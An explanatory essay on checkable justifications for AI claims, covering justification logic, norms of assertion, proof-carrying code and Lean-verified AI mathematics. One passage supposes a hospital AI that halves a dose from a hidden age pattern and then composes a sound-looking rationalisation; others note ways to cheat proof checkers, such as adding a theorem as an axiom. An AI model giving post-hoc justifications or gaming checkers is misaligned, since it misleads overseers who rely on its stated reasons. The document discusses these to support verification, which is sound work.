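# Checkable justifications for AI claims and decisions

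## What a checkable justification is and how it differs from a confidence score

A checkable justification is a structured record, attached to a claim or decision, that gives the reasons for it in a form someone else can verify. Mathematical proofs and bookkeepers' receipts serve this purpose. Most AI systems don't provide an equivalent. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, usually answers a question with a plain statement, sometimes adding a number or phrase to indicate its confidence, and often a paragraph of explanation.

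Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that an AI agent should be able to supply a "justificatory audit trail" on request. The trail would contain the evidence behind a conclusion, the tools the agent used, how it vetted its material, and the conditions under which the conclusion would no longer hold. In *Upholding Epistemic Agency* (2026), Jülich proposes a stricter rule for high-stakes domains. A system may assert or deny a claim only if it can provide a certificate that the public can inspect and contest. Otherwise, it must return "Undetermined".

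A justification object is any record that lists the premises behind a conclusion, the steps from those premises to the conclusion, and what someone would have to verify. Its leaves are the premises it does not justify further, such as a measurement, a passage in a source, or an assumption. The checker is the program or person that decides whether the object is valid, without having to trust whoever produced it.

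### One dose and three replies

Suppose an AI system in a hospital recommends giving a patient half the usual dose of a drug. It bases this on a lab result that shows poor kidney function and a rule on the drug's label to halve the dose in that case.

Real labels contain rules like this. The US label for the diabetes drug sitagliptin (FDA, *JANUVIA (sitagliptin) tablets, for oral use*, revised December 2023) sets the dose at 100 mg once a day, or 50 mg for patients whose eGFR is at least 30 but below 45. The eGFR is an estimate, from a blood test, of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. The British label for baricitinib, published by the medicines regulator MHRA, contains an explicit instruction to halve the dose for children with moderately impaired kidneys.

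Say the drug is sitagliptin and the patient's eGFR is 38. The doctor asks the system how it knows.

When a doctor asks an AI system to justify a recommendation, it could reply with a probability, say 94%. If the system is well calibrated, meaning that claims it gives 94% turn out to be true 94% of the time, this number is informative, and it is enough for some decisions. But the doctor can only accept or reject it. If someone from the lab calls an hour later to say that a technician mixed up two samples, nobody can tell from "94%" whether the recommendation depended on either of them.

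Or the system could reply with a fluent explanation that, given the patient's reduced renal function, a more conservative dose would be advisable, in line with standard guidance. This gives the doctor a little more information, but it doesn't identify the test result or the source of the guidance. The doctor can mostly judge only whether it sounds like something a competent colleague would write, and language models are very good at producing text that does. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns that text that mimics systematic deliberation can mislead users into unwarranted confidence because it implies a rigorous process.

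The system could also hand over a justification object:

- Claim: this patient should get 50 mg a day, half the usual dose.
- Lab leaf: the lab measured this patient's eGFR at 38 on Tuesday (with a pointer to the lab record).
- Label leaf: the dose is 50 mg for an eGFR of at least 30 and below 45 (with a pointer to section 2.2 of the label).
- Step: 38 lies in that range, so the rule applies and the dose is 50 mg.

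A pharmacist or a fairly simple program can look for 38 under the right name in the lab record, look for the rule on the label, and confirm that 38 is between 30 and 45. None of this requires trusting the AI system, and each of these checks could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which concerns explanations of what happens inside language models, argues that any check must be able to refute the explanation it tests. The doctor could probably find nothing in the records that would refute "a more conservative dose would be advisable".

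Writing the reasons out this way also exposes gaps. "Poor kidney function" fits both an eGFR of 20 and one of 38, but at 20 the label's dose is 25 mg, a quarter of the usual one. The step from the label's dosing rule to what this patient should get is also missing a leaf, the assumption that the rule is the right one to follow for this patient. That assumption is false for someone with a history of serious allergic reactions to sitagliptin, because the label rules out the drug for them. A strict checker would send the justification back and ask for the assumption in writing.

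### Sound reasons and real reasons

A justification is sound when its leaves are true and its steps support the conclusion, regardless of who produced it or how. Faithfulness is a separate property. Stated reasons are faithful when they are the ones that actually produced the answer. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a faithful explanation of a language model's decision identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine to guide the decision.

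Either property can hold without the other. Suppose the system learned from old prescriptions that patients over eighty tend to get half doses, and it answered "half" because this patient is 84. When the doctor asked for reasons, the system searched the files, found the eGFR and the label, and wrote the justification above. Its leaves are true and its step is valid, so the pharmacist is right to approve it, even though the patient's kidney function played no part in producing the answer. Barez and colleagues note that logically correct steps can have nothing to do with what led to the conclusion, as with ulterior motives and after-the-fact rationalisation.

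Suppose instead that the patient's eGFR is 53 and the system misreads it as 35. It looks up the label's range for 35, arrives at 50 mg, and reports those steps. The report describes exactly how the system reached its answer, but the justification is unsound because the label calls for no adjustment at 53, so the patient should get the full 100 mg. A checker who opens the lab record will see the mistake.

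Soundness matters most to the patient. If the kidneys are weak and the label has that rule, 50 mg is the right dose, however the system reached it. Faithfulness matters when someone wants to predict what the system will do next. A system that actually decides by age will also propose halving the dose for an 86-year-old with healthy kidneys. A checker would stop that error, because no true lab result supports it, but only if the hospital requires a checkable justification every time. Where the rules leave room for judgement, a system that looks for reasons after deciding may well find ones that look sound for more than one answer.

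Researchers use these words differently. Barez and colleagues use "soundness" for following the standards of correct reasoning and list it among the components of faithfulness, though they concede that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. *Why Not?* (2026), which covers mission-planning software, calls an explanation faithful when every claim in it can be verified against the planner's mathematical model. That is much closer to soundness as defined above. Plausibility is a separate property. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that an explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive while missing the computations that influenced the output.

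### Assertion and the duty to give reasons

In *Asserting*, the philosopher Robert Brandom (2019) argues that owing reasons for a claim is part of what it is to assert it. The speaker licenses others to use the claim as a premise and takes on the task of justifying it if someone challenges it. An assertion counts as acceptable until someone raises a specific question about it, and some challenges need a justification of their own. If the speaker fails to meet a proper challenge, others can no longer rest their own claims on that speaker's word.

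Someone who repeats another person's claim may pass challenges back to the original source. Similarly, a doctor who writes "50 mg" in the chart on an AI system's recommendation may refer a doubtful nurse to the system, provided that it can produce a justification for the dose. If it can't, the doctor has to defend the dose personally or withdraw it.

On Brandom's account, someone who makes a claim has a duty to respond to challenges, but the community decides what counts as an appropriate justification. The account does not by itself rule out the response "this system is right in 94% of such cases". That response is also a further claim from which the original one follows with some probability, and a hospital might accept it.

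The other leading account of assertion gives less support to bare numbers. In *Knowing and asserting*, Williamson (1996) compares assertion to a game with constitutive rules and defends the rule that one must assert something only if one knows it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* lays out the evidence from ordinary conversation. "How do you know?" is almost never an improper response to an assertion, even though the speaker never mentioned knowing it. A speaker who then answers "well, probably" has replaced the original claim with a weaker one.

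*Knowledge, assertion and lotteries* (1996) considers one ticket in a lottery with 20 million tickets and a single winner. The probability that the ticket loses is 0.99999995, which is higher than the confidence any doctor or AI system has in almost any claim. Before the draw, it is fine to say "It's probably a loser", but saying flatly "It's a loser" seems wrong, and the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know it. If so, a high probability short of certainty is never enough by itself to justify a flat assertion, and a system whose only ground for recommending the half dose is its 94% confidence should include "probably" in the recommendation.

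Williamson's rule still doesn't require a justification object, because it asks only for knowledge, and a speaker can know something without being able to set out how they know it. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken proposes a norm that comes closer, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts among the rivals. It requires the speaker to be able to articulate reasons, and how good they have to be depends on the context. Of the many other rivals, some require only that the claim be true, and others only that it be reasonable to believe, in which case the flat lottery assertion is permissible and its oddness needs some other explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* records Peter Pagin's observation that chess players rarely disagree about the rules of chess, while philosophers disagree a great deal about the supposed rule of assertion. Herman Cappelen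 denies that assertion is a distinct kind of act at all.

An AI system also may not assert anything. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI Assertion*, hold that an asserter must produce outputs with a descriptive function and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. It is hard to see how a nurse would sanction a dosing program. They also discuss AI systems that generate assertions by proxy, on behalf of people, and many researchers hold a chatbot's owner responsible for what it says. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* objects that people cannot make sense of talking to chatbots without attributing responsibility to the chatbots themselves. This dispute matters less for design than it might seem, because whether the hospital, the vendor or the program has to answer the nurse, it needs more than "94%" to answer with.

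### Where reasons stop

People who can ask for a reason can also ask for the reason behind it. A doctor might justify a 50 mg dose by citing the lab result and the label. If asked why the lab result should be believed, the doctor can say that the analyser is accurate, and if asked about that, that it gave the right reading on a control sample this morning. Ancient sceptics turned this into a general argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its discussion of Pyrrhonian skepticism. Each time the challenger asks, the defender has three options. The defender can give no further reason, which leaves the chain resting on an unsupported assertion, or repeat an earlier reason, which makes the chain circular, or give a new reason, which the challenger can question again, and nobody can keep giving new reasons forever.

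Philosophers have defended every response to the regress of reasons, in which each belief needs another to support it. Ali Hasan, in *The Structure of Justification*, finds a problem with each response. Infinitists accept an endless series of reasons, but adding more beliefs brings none of them closer to the truth. Coherentists hold that beliefs justify one another, but beliefs can fit together well and still have no connection to the world. For example, a referral letter, a discharge note and an AI summary may all agree on an eGFR of 38 because the figure was copied from one to the next. Foundationalists say that some beliefs are justified without depending on others, and then have to explain which ones and why.

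A justification object is a finite file, so it cannot give reasons without end, as infinitism would require. The claims where it stops are its leaves, and they may be false. Hasan shows how little a valid inference establishes on its own with this argument: aliens have abducted every human over six feet tall, I am over six feet tall, so aliens have abducted me. A checker who looks only at the steps would pass it. The object does show where the remaining doubt lies. Anyone who distrusts the dose can see that it depends on one blood test and one table, and can check both. How far down to go is partly a practical choice. Ward staff will normally stop at the lab's report, but an inspector investigating the lab will go further.

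The steps have their own regress, which Lewis Carroll identified in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles has two premises from Euclid, A and B, and the conclusion Z that follows from them. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks it to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C and has him write it down, but still doesn't accept Z, because that would take another premise, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they have written down a thousand and one of these premises and are no closer to the end.

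The same could happen on the ward. Let A be the rule that an eGFR of at least 30 and below 45 means 50 mg, B the fact that this patient's eGFR is 38, and Z the conclusion that the dose is 50 mg. A stubborn checker could accept A and B but ask for the principle that leads from them to Z, and then for another that leads from A, B and the first principle to Z. Adding lines to the record will never satisfy this checker. At some point the checker has to draw the inference, so at least one rule must be built into how the checker works rather than written in the record. People who rely on a justification object therefore accept the leaves and the checker without further argument. They can keep both small and open to inspection, but they can't eliminate either.

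### The positions

People who want better grounds for AI claims disagree about which premises a justification can rest on, what should check it, and whether to ask for reasons at all. Advocates of proof want every step in a formal language so that a program can verify it. Advocates of traceable sources care more about the premises, and want each claim to carry a record of the documents and data behind it. Argumentation theorists point out that most everyday reasons are defeasible, meaning that new information can weaken them, and would let a claim stand only if it survives objections. Defenders of track records think a system that has been right often enough doesn't need to state reasons. Some researchers insist that the stated reasons be the real causes of the answer, since even a sound justification composed afterwards doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do in the next case.

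## Justification logic: a claim carries a named reason

Justification logic is a family of formal systems in which a statement that someone knows or believes something includes a name for the reason. The logician Sergei Artemov introduced the first of them, the Logic of Proofs (LP), in 1995. Older logics of knowledge use □F to mean "the agent knows F", without giving a reason. Artemov replaced the box with a term t, giving t:F, which means "t is a justification for F". A term is an expression with parts, like 3 × (2 + 5), so a reader can see the smaller reasons it combines.

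The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) uses Abraham Lincoln's height to show how t:F differs from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's older account of knowledge. On Hintikka's account, someone knows that Lincoln was tall if he was tall in every situation compatible with what they know. But hardly anyone asked "How do you know?" would answer that way. They would mention a book or a photograph, and t:F requires a particular reason of this kind.

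### The axioms

Terms start from variables and constants. A variable (x, y, z) stands for a reason whose content the logic leaves open, such as a lab record. A constant (a, b, c) stands for the reason behind an axiom, which nobody analyses further. Three operations build larger terms, and LP adds these axioms to ordinary propositional logic:

- Application: s:(F→G) → (t:F → (s·t):G)
- Sum: s:F → (s+t):F, and t:F → (s+t):F
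- Factivity: t:F → F
- Checker: t:F → !t:(t:F)

All justification logics have the application axiom. If s is a reason for "if F then G" and t is a reason for F, then s·t is a reason for G. Each dot marks one use of modus ponens, the rule for inferring G from F and "if F then G".

The sum axioms mean that a reason stays a reason when someone adds more material to it. The encyclopedia compares s and t to two volumes of a reference work. If one volume contains a good reason for F, so does the set, even if the volumes disagree or cover different subjects. If x is a lab record that supports an eGFR of 38, then x combined with an unrelated document, such as the hospital's lunch menu, supports it too. A system that attached the patient's whole file to every claim would therefore satisfy the axioms. Some logics omit the sum operation. *Epistemic Modeling with Justifications* (Artemov, 2017) starts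 from one that has only application.

Factivity means that any claim with a justification is true. This holds for mathematical proofs, which LP was built to describe, but it is too strong for lab records, because a technician can mix up two samples and still produce a normal-looking record. If we said that a record of the wrong sample was never a justification, nobody could tell from a record alone whether it was one.

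Under the checker axiom, if t justifies F, then !t is a reason to accept that t justifies F. The encyclopedia's examples of !t include a referee's report on a proof and the output of a program that has verified one. A pharmacist's signature under the dose calculation would serve the same purpose. Proof-carrying code is a related arrangement in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the recipient's machine checks.

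A certificate that something fails to justify a claim would also be useful. Some logics add an operation for this, with the axiom ¬t:F → ?t:(¬t:F). The operation can't work for mathematical proofs because the term ?t depends on t alone, so it would have to be a single proof that t fails to prove each of infinitely many statements. A real proof checker takes both the proof and the claim as input, and a rejection slip from the pharmacy likewise has to name the rejected dose.

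A constant specification lists which axioms the agent accepts as justified, and by which constants. An entry has the form c:A, where A is an axiom, and a longer entry d:(c:A) gives a reason for accepting the shorter one. An agent with an empty list is a complete sceptic. No statement of the form t:F is provable, though the agent can still work out what would follow if x justified A. In the fullest list, every axiom has a constant, and so does every entry, to any depth. Modus ponens is a rule rather than an entry in the list, however deep the list goes, and this stops the Tortoise's regress.

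Logicians drop factivity when they describe belief, because people can have reasons for false beliefs. They can then keep or drop the checker axiom. Each choice corresponds to an older logic that uses the box.

| Logic | Axioms beyond application and sum | Counterpart with □ | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | none | K | belief |
| JD | nothing justifies a contradiction, ¬(t:⊥) | D | consistent belief |
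| J4 | checker | K4 | belief with verification |
| JT | factivity | T | knowledge |
| LP | factivity and checker | S4 | mathematical proof, knowledge with verification |

### The dose as a term

With its missing assumption added, the earlier justification for 50 mg of sitagliptin needs five statements and four reasons. Let E be "this patient's eGFR is 38", R "the eGFR is at least 30 and below 45", N "the label's dosing rule is the right one for this patient", and D "the dose is 50 mg". The fifth statement, which comes from the label, is that R leads to D. For the reasons, let x be the lab record, y section 2.2 of the label, and z a check of the patient's history against the label's exclusions. The fourth reason, the constant a, covers the arithmetic. Strictly, constants cover only axioms, so this treats simple arithmetic as axiomatic.

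1. x:E, from the lab record.
2. a:(E→R), because 38 lies between 30 and 45.
3. (a·x):R, by application from 2 and 1.
4. y:(N→(R→D)), from the label.
5. z:N, from the patient's history.
6. (y·z):(R→D), by application from 4 and 5.
7. ((y·z)·(a·x)):D, by application from 6 and 3.

In an older logic of knowledge, the same steps would end with □D, "known: 50 mg". If the lab then phoned about the mixed-up samples, nobody could tell from □D whether the recommendation was affected. The term in line 7 shows that it is, because it contains x. Since x occurs only in the part that supports R, the reasoning from the label and the history, y·z, is unaffected. If a new blood test gives an eGFR of 41, the pharmacist can replace a·x with a corresponding pair and keep the rest. If it gives 53, these materials no longer yield a reason for 50 mg.

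But a pharmacist who received only the term ((y·z)·(a·x)) would still need to know what each letter stands for and what it is supposed to establish. A usable justification object must therefore include the statements as well as the term.

### The realization theorem

LP came out of a problem about mathematical proof. Constructive mathematicians hold that a statement is true when there is a proof of it. In 1933 Kurt Gödel tried to capture this by reading □F as "F is provable". His principles are those of the logic S4: □(F→G) → (□F→□G), □F→F, □F→□□F, and a rule for putting □ in front of any theorem.

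Gödel saw that this box could not mean "provable in arithmetic". If F is a contradiction, ⊥, the second principle becomes □⊥→⊥, which amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent. By his second incompleteness theorem, a consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

Naming the proof removes the difficulty. We can check mechanically whether a particular t proves F. If it does, arithmetic proves F and therefore t:F→F. If it doesn't, arithmetic proves that t is not a proof of F, and t:F→F follows trivially. Gödel proposed explicit proofs in a 1938 lecture, but it wasn't published until 1995, and Artemov had rediscovered the idea by then.

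The realization theorem connects LP and S4. It is easy to show that replacing every term in a theorem of LP with a box gives a theorem of S4. Artemov proved the harder converse, that the boxes in any theorem of S4 can all be replaced with terms to give a theorem of LP.

Fitting (2018), in *What Are Justification Logics?*, works through the S4 theorem (□P ∨ □Q) → □(□P ∨ □Q), which means that someone who knows P or knows Q also knows that this is so. With explicit reasons it becomes

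(x:P ∨ y:Q) → (a·!x + b·!y):(x:P ∨ y:Q).

Here x and y are new variables, unrelated to the dose. Suppose x is a reason for P. By the checker axiom, !x is a reason for x:P. The constant a justifies the tautology that x:P implies "x:P or y:Q", so a·!x is a reason for that disjunction. If y is a reason for Q instead, b·!y is a reason for the disjunction by the same argument. The sum of the two terms is a reason for it in either case, so we don't need to know in advance which case holds. The boxes before the main arrow have become input variables, and the box after it has become a term computed from them.

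Artemov's general proof starts from an S4 proof without lemmas, so every formula in it is a piece of the final theorem and each box can be followed through the whole proof. Boxes in input positions get variables. A box in an output position enters at particular steps, and the reasoning that leads to each such step can be turned into a term, with a constant for each axiom and a dot for each modus ponens. This works because LP has a property called internalization, meaning that if F is a theorem, so is t:F for some t built from the proof of F. Where the same box enters in several places, a sum joins the terms. *Self-referentiality in Justification Logic* (2019) notes that the constructive proof is also an algorithm for finding the terms.

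Fitting describes the result as showing that the box concealed a structure of information. The theorem shows this only for logical laws about knowledge. "The doctor knows that the dose is 50 mg" is not a theorem of S4, so no algorithm can recover the lab record and the label from it. Someone has to record those reasons when making the claim.

Roman Kuznets proved that translating S4 into LP requires constants that justify statements about themselves, written c:A(c). K and D, the two weakest logics in the table, can be translated without them. Artemov's arithmetical reading of LP handles this self-reference with a fixed-point construction, so it causes no inconsistency, but the reasons behind a law of S4 don't always form a simple chain from premises to conclusion.

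### Fitting's models

Artemov first read terms as proofs in arithmetic. Later models, as *Intuitionistic Justification Logic, Semantically* (2026) recounts, let them stand for evidence of other kinds. The standard models come from Fitting. They start from a set of possible worlds, with a relation that links each world to the worlds the agent there considers possible. An evidence function then assigns to each term t and formula F the worlds at which t is admissible evidence for F. The formula t:F is true at a world when two conditions hold:

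- F is true at every world accessible from it.
- t is admissible evidence for F at that world.

Fitting compares the second condition to a trial, where a judge may admit testimony as relevant but the jury still has to decide whether it is true.

A justification can fail in two ways. If the doctor thinks the samples may have been swapped, 50 mg is the wrong dose in some accessible world, so no term justifies the claim that 50 mg is right. Or the doctor may have no doubt about the dose, but the term offered, such as the patient's parking ticket, is not evidence for it.

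The evidence function must respect the operations. Wherever s is admissible for F→G and t is admissible for F, s·t must be admissible for G. Wherever s or t is admissible for a formula, s+t must be too. Factivity requires each world to be accessible from itself, so that anything true at all worlds accessible from it is also true at that world. The checker axiom needs further conditions, including that !t is admissible for t:F wherever t is admissible for F.

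### Red barns and dead prime ministers

A belief can be true and supported by reasons without being knowledge. Edmund Gettier's 1963 examples made this point famous, and two related cases have become standard tests for justification logic.

In the first, which Alvin Goldman and Saul Kripke devised, someone unknowingly drives through an area full of papier-mâché barns and happens to look at a real one. The driver believes it is a barn but doesn't know it, since a fake would have looked the same. But this barn is red and none of the fakes are, so the driver knows that it is a red barn. Being a red barn entails being a barn, so the driver seems to know something without knowing its obvious consequence.

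The case is hard even to describe with a box. Let B stand for "it is a barn" and, from here on, let R stand for "it is red". Both □(B∧R) and □(B∧R→B) count as knowledge, and together they yield □B. But we also wrote □B for the belief that falls short of knowledge.

With terms, the driver's two reasons for B give two different statements. Let u be the driver's ordinary impression of a barn, v the impression of a red barn, and a the reason for the logical truth B∧R→B. The driver starts with u:B, v:(B∧R) and a:(B∧R→B). Application gives (a·v):B. The driver therefore knows that it is a barn, for the reason a·v, while u:B remains a mere belief. The derivation of (a·v):B doesn't use the faulty reason u.

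This solution is tidy, but the axioms don't determine that v is a good reason and u a bad one. Those labels come from the person telling the story, who knows where the fakes are. Artemov also concedes that two separate boxes, one for knowledge and one for justified belief, could reproduce the analysis.

He thinks that Bertrand Russell's case from 1912 needs more. A man believes that the late Prime Minister's name began with a B. It did, because the late Prime Minister was Sir Henry Campbell Bannerman, but the man believes it because he thinks the late Prime Minister was Mr Balfour. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Justification Logic* points out that the name was really Campbell-Bannerman, which begins with a C.)

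Let B now be the statement about the initial, r the right reason and w the wrong one. With two boxes we can record that B is true, that the man has a justified belief in it, and that he doesn't know it. That description fits equally well if nobody has the right reason, so it doesn't record r. Artemov gives a parallel example in which a pupil may conclude that 16/64 equals 1/4 by dividing top and bottom by 16 or by crossing out the two sixes.

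Explicit terms keep both reasons, but telling them apart takes some care. We assume w:B, r:B and r:B→B, where the last formula means that r is factive for B. The last two assumptions give B. Since anything implies a truth, w:B→B then follows as well, and the wrong reason w looks as trustworthy as the right reason r.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy exposes it by removing r:B and checking whether w:B→B still follows. A small model shows that it doesn't. Take a single world with no accessible worlds, make B false there, and let every term be admissible evidence for every formula, except that r is not admissible evidence for B. Then w:B is true, because the requirement that B hold in all accessible worlds is met vacuously. r:B is false, so r:B→B is true. But w:B→B is false, so it had followed earlier only because the right reason, r, established B.

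The hospital system that halved the dose because the patient was 84 is in the same position as Russell's man. It has two reasons for a true claim, the pattern in old prescriptions and the kidney result, and it relied on the first. Artemov's later models distinguish between the justifications an agent accepts and those that produce knowledge. An auditor who applied this distinction to an AI system would still have to find out which justification the system had accepted.

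### Logical omniscience

In the older logics, an agent knows every consequence of what it knows, because □(F→G) and □F always yield □G. Anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would therefore know every theorem, however long the proof. No person or computer can do this, and logicians call the discrepancy the problem of logical omniscience.

Application replaces that principle with one that records each inference. Given a reason s for F→G and a reason t for F, someone has to build s·t to get a reason for G. A conclusion a thousand steps away takes a thousand such constructions unless some can be reused. Artemov and Kuznets have therefore treated logical omniscience as a question of computational complexity.

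Terms also distinguish statements that the older logics treat as equivalent. "0 = 0" and Fermat's Last Theorem are both provable, so they are true in all the same worlds, and in the older logics an agent that knows one knows the other. But a proof of "0 = 0" doesn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem. In a justification logic, a term t can justify one without justifying the other. To get from a reason for one to a reason for the other, the agent needs a further reason, u, for the claim that the two are equivalent.

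Justification logic doesn't remove logical omniscience altogether. If the constant specification covers every axiom, internalization guarantees that each theorem has some term, so an ideal agent still has a reason for every theorem. Reading t:F as "there is a reason for F somewhere" brings back the old principles, as the realization theorem would lead one to expect. The benefit comes from requiring the term itself, because a pharmacist then only has to follow the dots in the one term on the screen, without knowing everything that follows from the label.

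### Retraction, bad leaves and degrees

A hospital also needs to withdraw claims, which justification logic handles poorly. Suppose the lab sends a note, n, reporting that the samples were swapped. The sum axiom turns x:E into (x+n):E, so the lab result together with the note that discredits it still counts as a reason for the eGFR of 38. New premises never cancel a conclusion already drawn. The term shows the pharmacist which reasons to check, but deleting x:E is not a step in the logic, so someone has to remove it by hand and redo the derivation.

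LP and JD also handle conflicting evidence poorly. Suppose one record gives an eGFR of 38 and another gives 53 for the same sample. In LP, the records can't both be reasons for their figures, because factivity would make both figures correct. JD has no factivity, but *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics and the Surprise Test Paradox* (2014) proves that a reason for not-A in JD still excludes every reason for A. The reason for not-A becomes a reason for "A implies a contradiction". Applying that to a reason for A would justify a contradiction, which JD forbids.

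The basic logic J allows both records, but the same construction then produces a reason for a contradiction. Since a contradiction implies everything, one more application produces a reason for any dose. None of these logics lets the pharmacist weigh one record against the other, so some logicians have added defeasible terms, using ideas from argumentation theory.

The choice of leaves is just as open, because whoever builds a Fitting model decides what counts as admissible evidence. They could admit a horoscope as evidence for a kidney result, and every axiom would still hold as long as the evidence function respects the operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states that justification logic doesn't analyse what makes t a justification for F. A hospital would have to decide by other means which labs and labels to trust.

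In ordinary justification logic, a term x either justifies a claim E or doesn't, with no degrees in between. Some variants add degrees. Robert Milnikel's logic of uncertain justifications attaches a degree of confidence to x:E, and the probabilistic justification logics of Ioannis Kokkinis and colleagues allow statements such as "the probability of x:E is at least 0.9".

Combining the numbers requires an assumption about how errors in the leaves are related. Suppose the lab record and the check of the patient's history are each right with probability 0.9, and everything else in the dose term is certain. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.81. If the most likely error is that someone opened the wrong patient's file, the two leaves tend to fail together, and the probability that both are right could be as high as 0.9. Without any assumption about how the errors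 are related, we know only that this probability is at least 0.8. The term lists the two leaves but doesn't show whether they came from the same file.

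## The case for machine-checked proofs of AI claims

Advocates of machine-checked proof want an AI system to write its justification in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. If the premises are true and the checker works, the conclusion of a proof that passes is true, even if the author was careless, dishonest or a model that nobody understands. Fluent writing can mislead a human reviewer, but it doesn't affect a proof checker, which only confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule.

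Machine checking works because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. The search may take a huge model and weeks of computing. The checker can be a fairly short program that people have read and tested, and it can stay the same when a stronger model replaces the old one. People could then rely on results from a system far more capable than they are without understanding how the system works.

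### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this division of labour in the 1990s for running programs from strangers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that an operating system publish a safety policy and accept programs that come with a formal proof that they obey it. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) described the general method. A digital signature shows who made a program, but trusted people also make mistakes, and some act maliciously. A proof shows that the program itself obeys the policy. It serves as a certificate for an action, since the recipient is deciding whether to run the code.

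The recipient writes the policy, which contains rules for which operations a program may carry out and when, and an interface that specifies what must be true when the program starts and ends. The producer writes the program and proves that it complies, which can be slow and may need human help. The recipient quickly checks the proof once and can then run the program many times without further safety checks.

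Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the integers in a list. The recipient's software works through the instructions and collects the conditions that need proving. An instruction that reads from memory adds the condition that the address is safe to read. A branch adds one condition for each path. For the loop, the producer supplies an invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. The invariant in this example is that one register contains a list and another contains an integer. The result is a single logical formula, and if it is provable, the routine obeys the policy. Producer and recipient both compute this formula, so the producer can't substitute a valid proof of an easier one. If someone tampers with the program or the proof in transit, the check will usually fail, and if it passes, the program received is still safe.

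The recipient still has to trust the checker and the policy. In this example, the policy covers only memory access and data types. A routine that returned 0 for every list would pass, because 0 is an integer.

### Lean and AI mathematics

In mathematics, AI systems now produce large numbers of machine-checkable proofs, mostly in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A part of Lean called the kernel checks the proofs. Mathematicians have also built a shared library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

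Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. Hales notes that in September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can use to verify their own papers.

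The largest release so far shows both what Lean adds and how easily people can overstate it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 problems and withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on its construction. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. The three withdrawn papers did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's formal mathematics blog.

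So the withdrawals aren't evidence against Lean, but they are weak evidence for it at best, since all three stem from one mistake and the papers with Lean code may have been in areas where Mathlib was already well developed. Still, proof checkers are good at catching wrong signs, because the steps that rely on them normally fail.

A paper can also have Lean code without having a checked proof of its main result. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is meant to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so Lean hasn't confirmed the full result, and OpenAI never claimed that it had.

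Someone who receives a Lean proof therefore has some checking to do. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists checks that the code compiles, that the build includes the file with the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the last check, a producer could add the desired theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. If the producer might cheat, Lean's reference manual recommends that a trusted person write the theorem statement. A separate tool then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through a checker and confirms that it proves that statement. Necula's recipient computes the formula independently for the same reason.

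Checkers can also have bugs. Lean's developers (2026) fixed one in July that could have let a malicious program make the kernel accept a false theorem. Running several independently written checkers makes an undetected error less likely, though a determined producer could still look for a flaw in each. The Lean Kernel Arena tests such checkers on both valid and invalid proofs. Large proofs can also take a lot of memory to check. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes, according to Xena. Succinct cryptographic proofs could reduce this work.

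### EG-VAR: from a table to a verified claim

A mathematical proof can start from axioms, but a claim about a patient or a country has to start from data, which Lean can't retrieve. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) presents EG-VAR, a system that brings data into Lean proofs under strict conditions. It answers questions about tables, such as which US state has the highest rate of new HIV infections.

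The first layer consists of tools that run fixed queries, such as looking up a cell or finding the row with the largest value in a column. When a query runs, the software around the model issues a token that records the query, the source and the result. The language model can't create these tokens. For the HIV question, the tokens might record that a certain row has the largest rate and that its "state" cell contains "alabama".

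Those facts are only about a table, so the second layer connects them to the question about Alabama with rules, called lifts, that specify how to read the table. One lift might be that the "state" column identifies what a row describes, so if a row has the largest rate, the state it names has the largest rate. Each table needs its own set of lifts, and a table of country populations has 63. The system adds the lifts to Lean as axioms, so the guarantee depends on someone having audited them.

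The third layer is the Lean kernel, which alone can label a claim "Verified". Only one rule creates this label, and that rule requires a token from a tool. The fourth layer is the language model, which chooses queries, proposes an answer and writes a proof. If the kernel rejects the proof, the model can use the error message to try again. If the model runs out of attempts, the system abstains.

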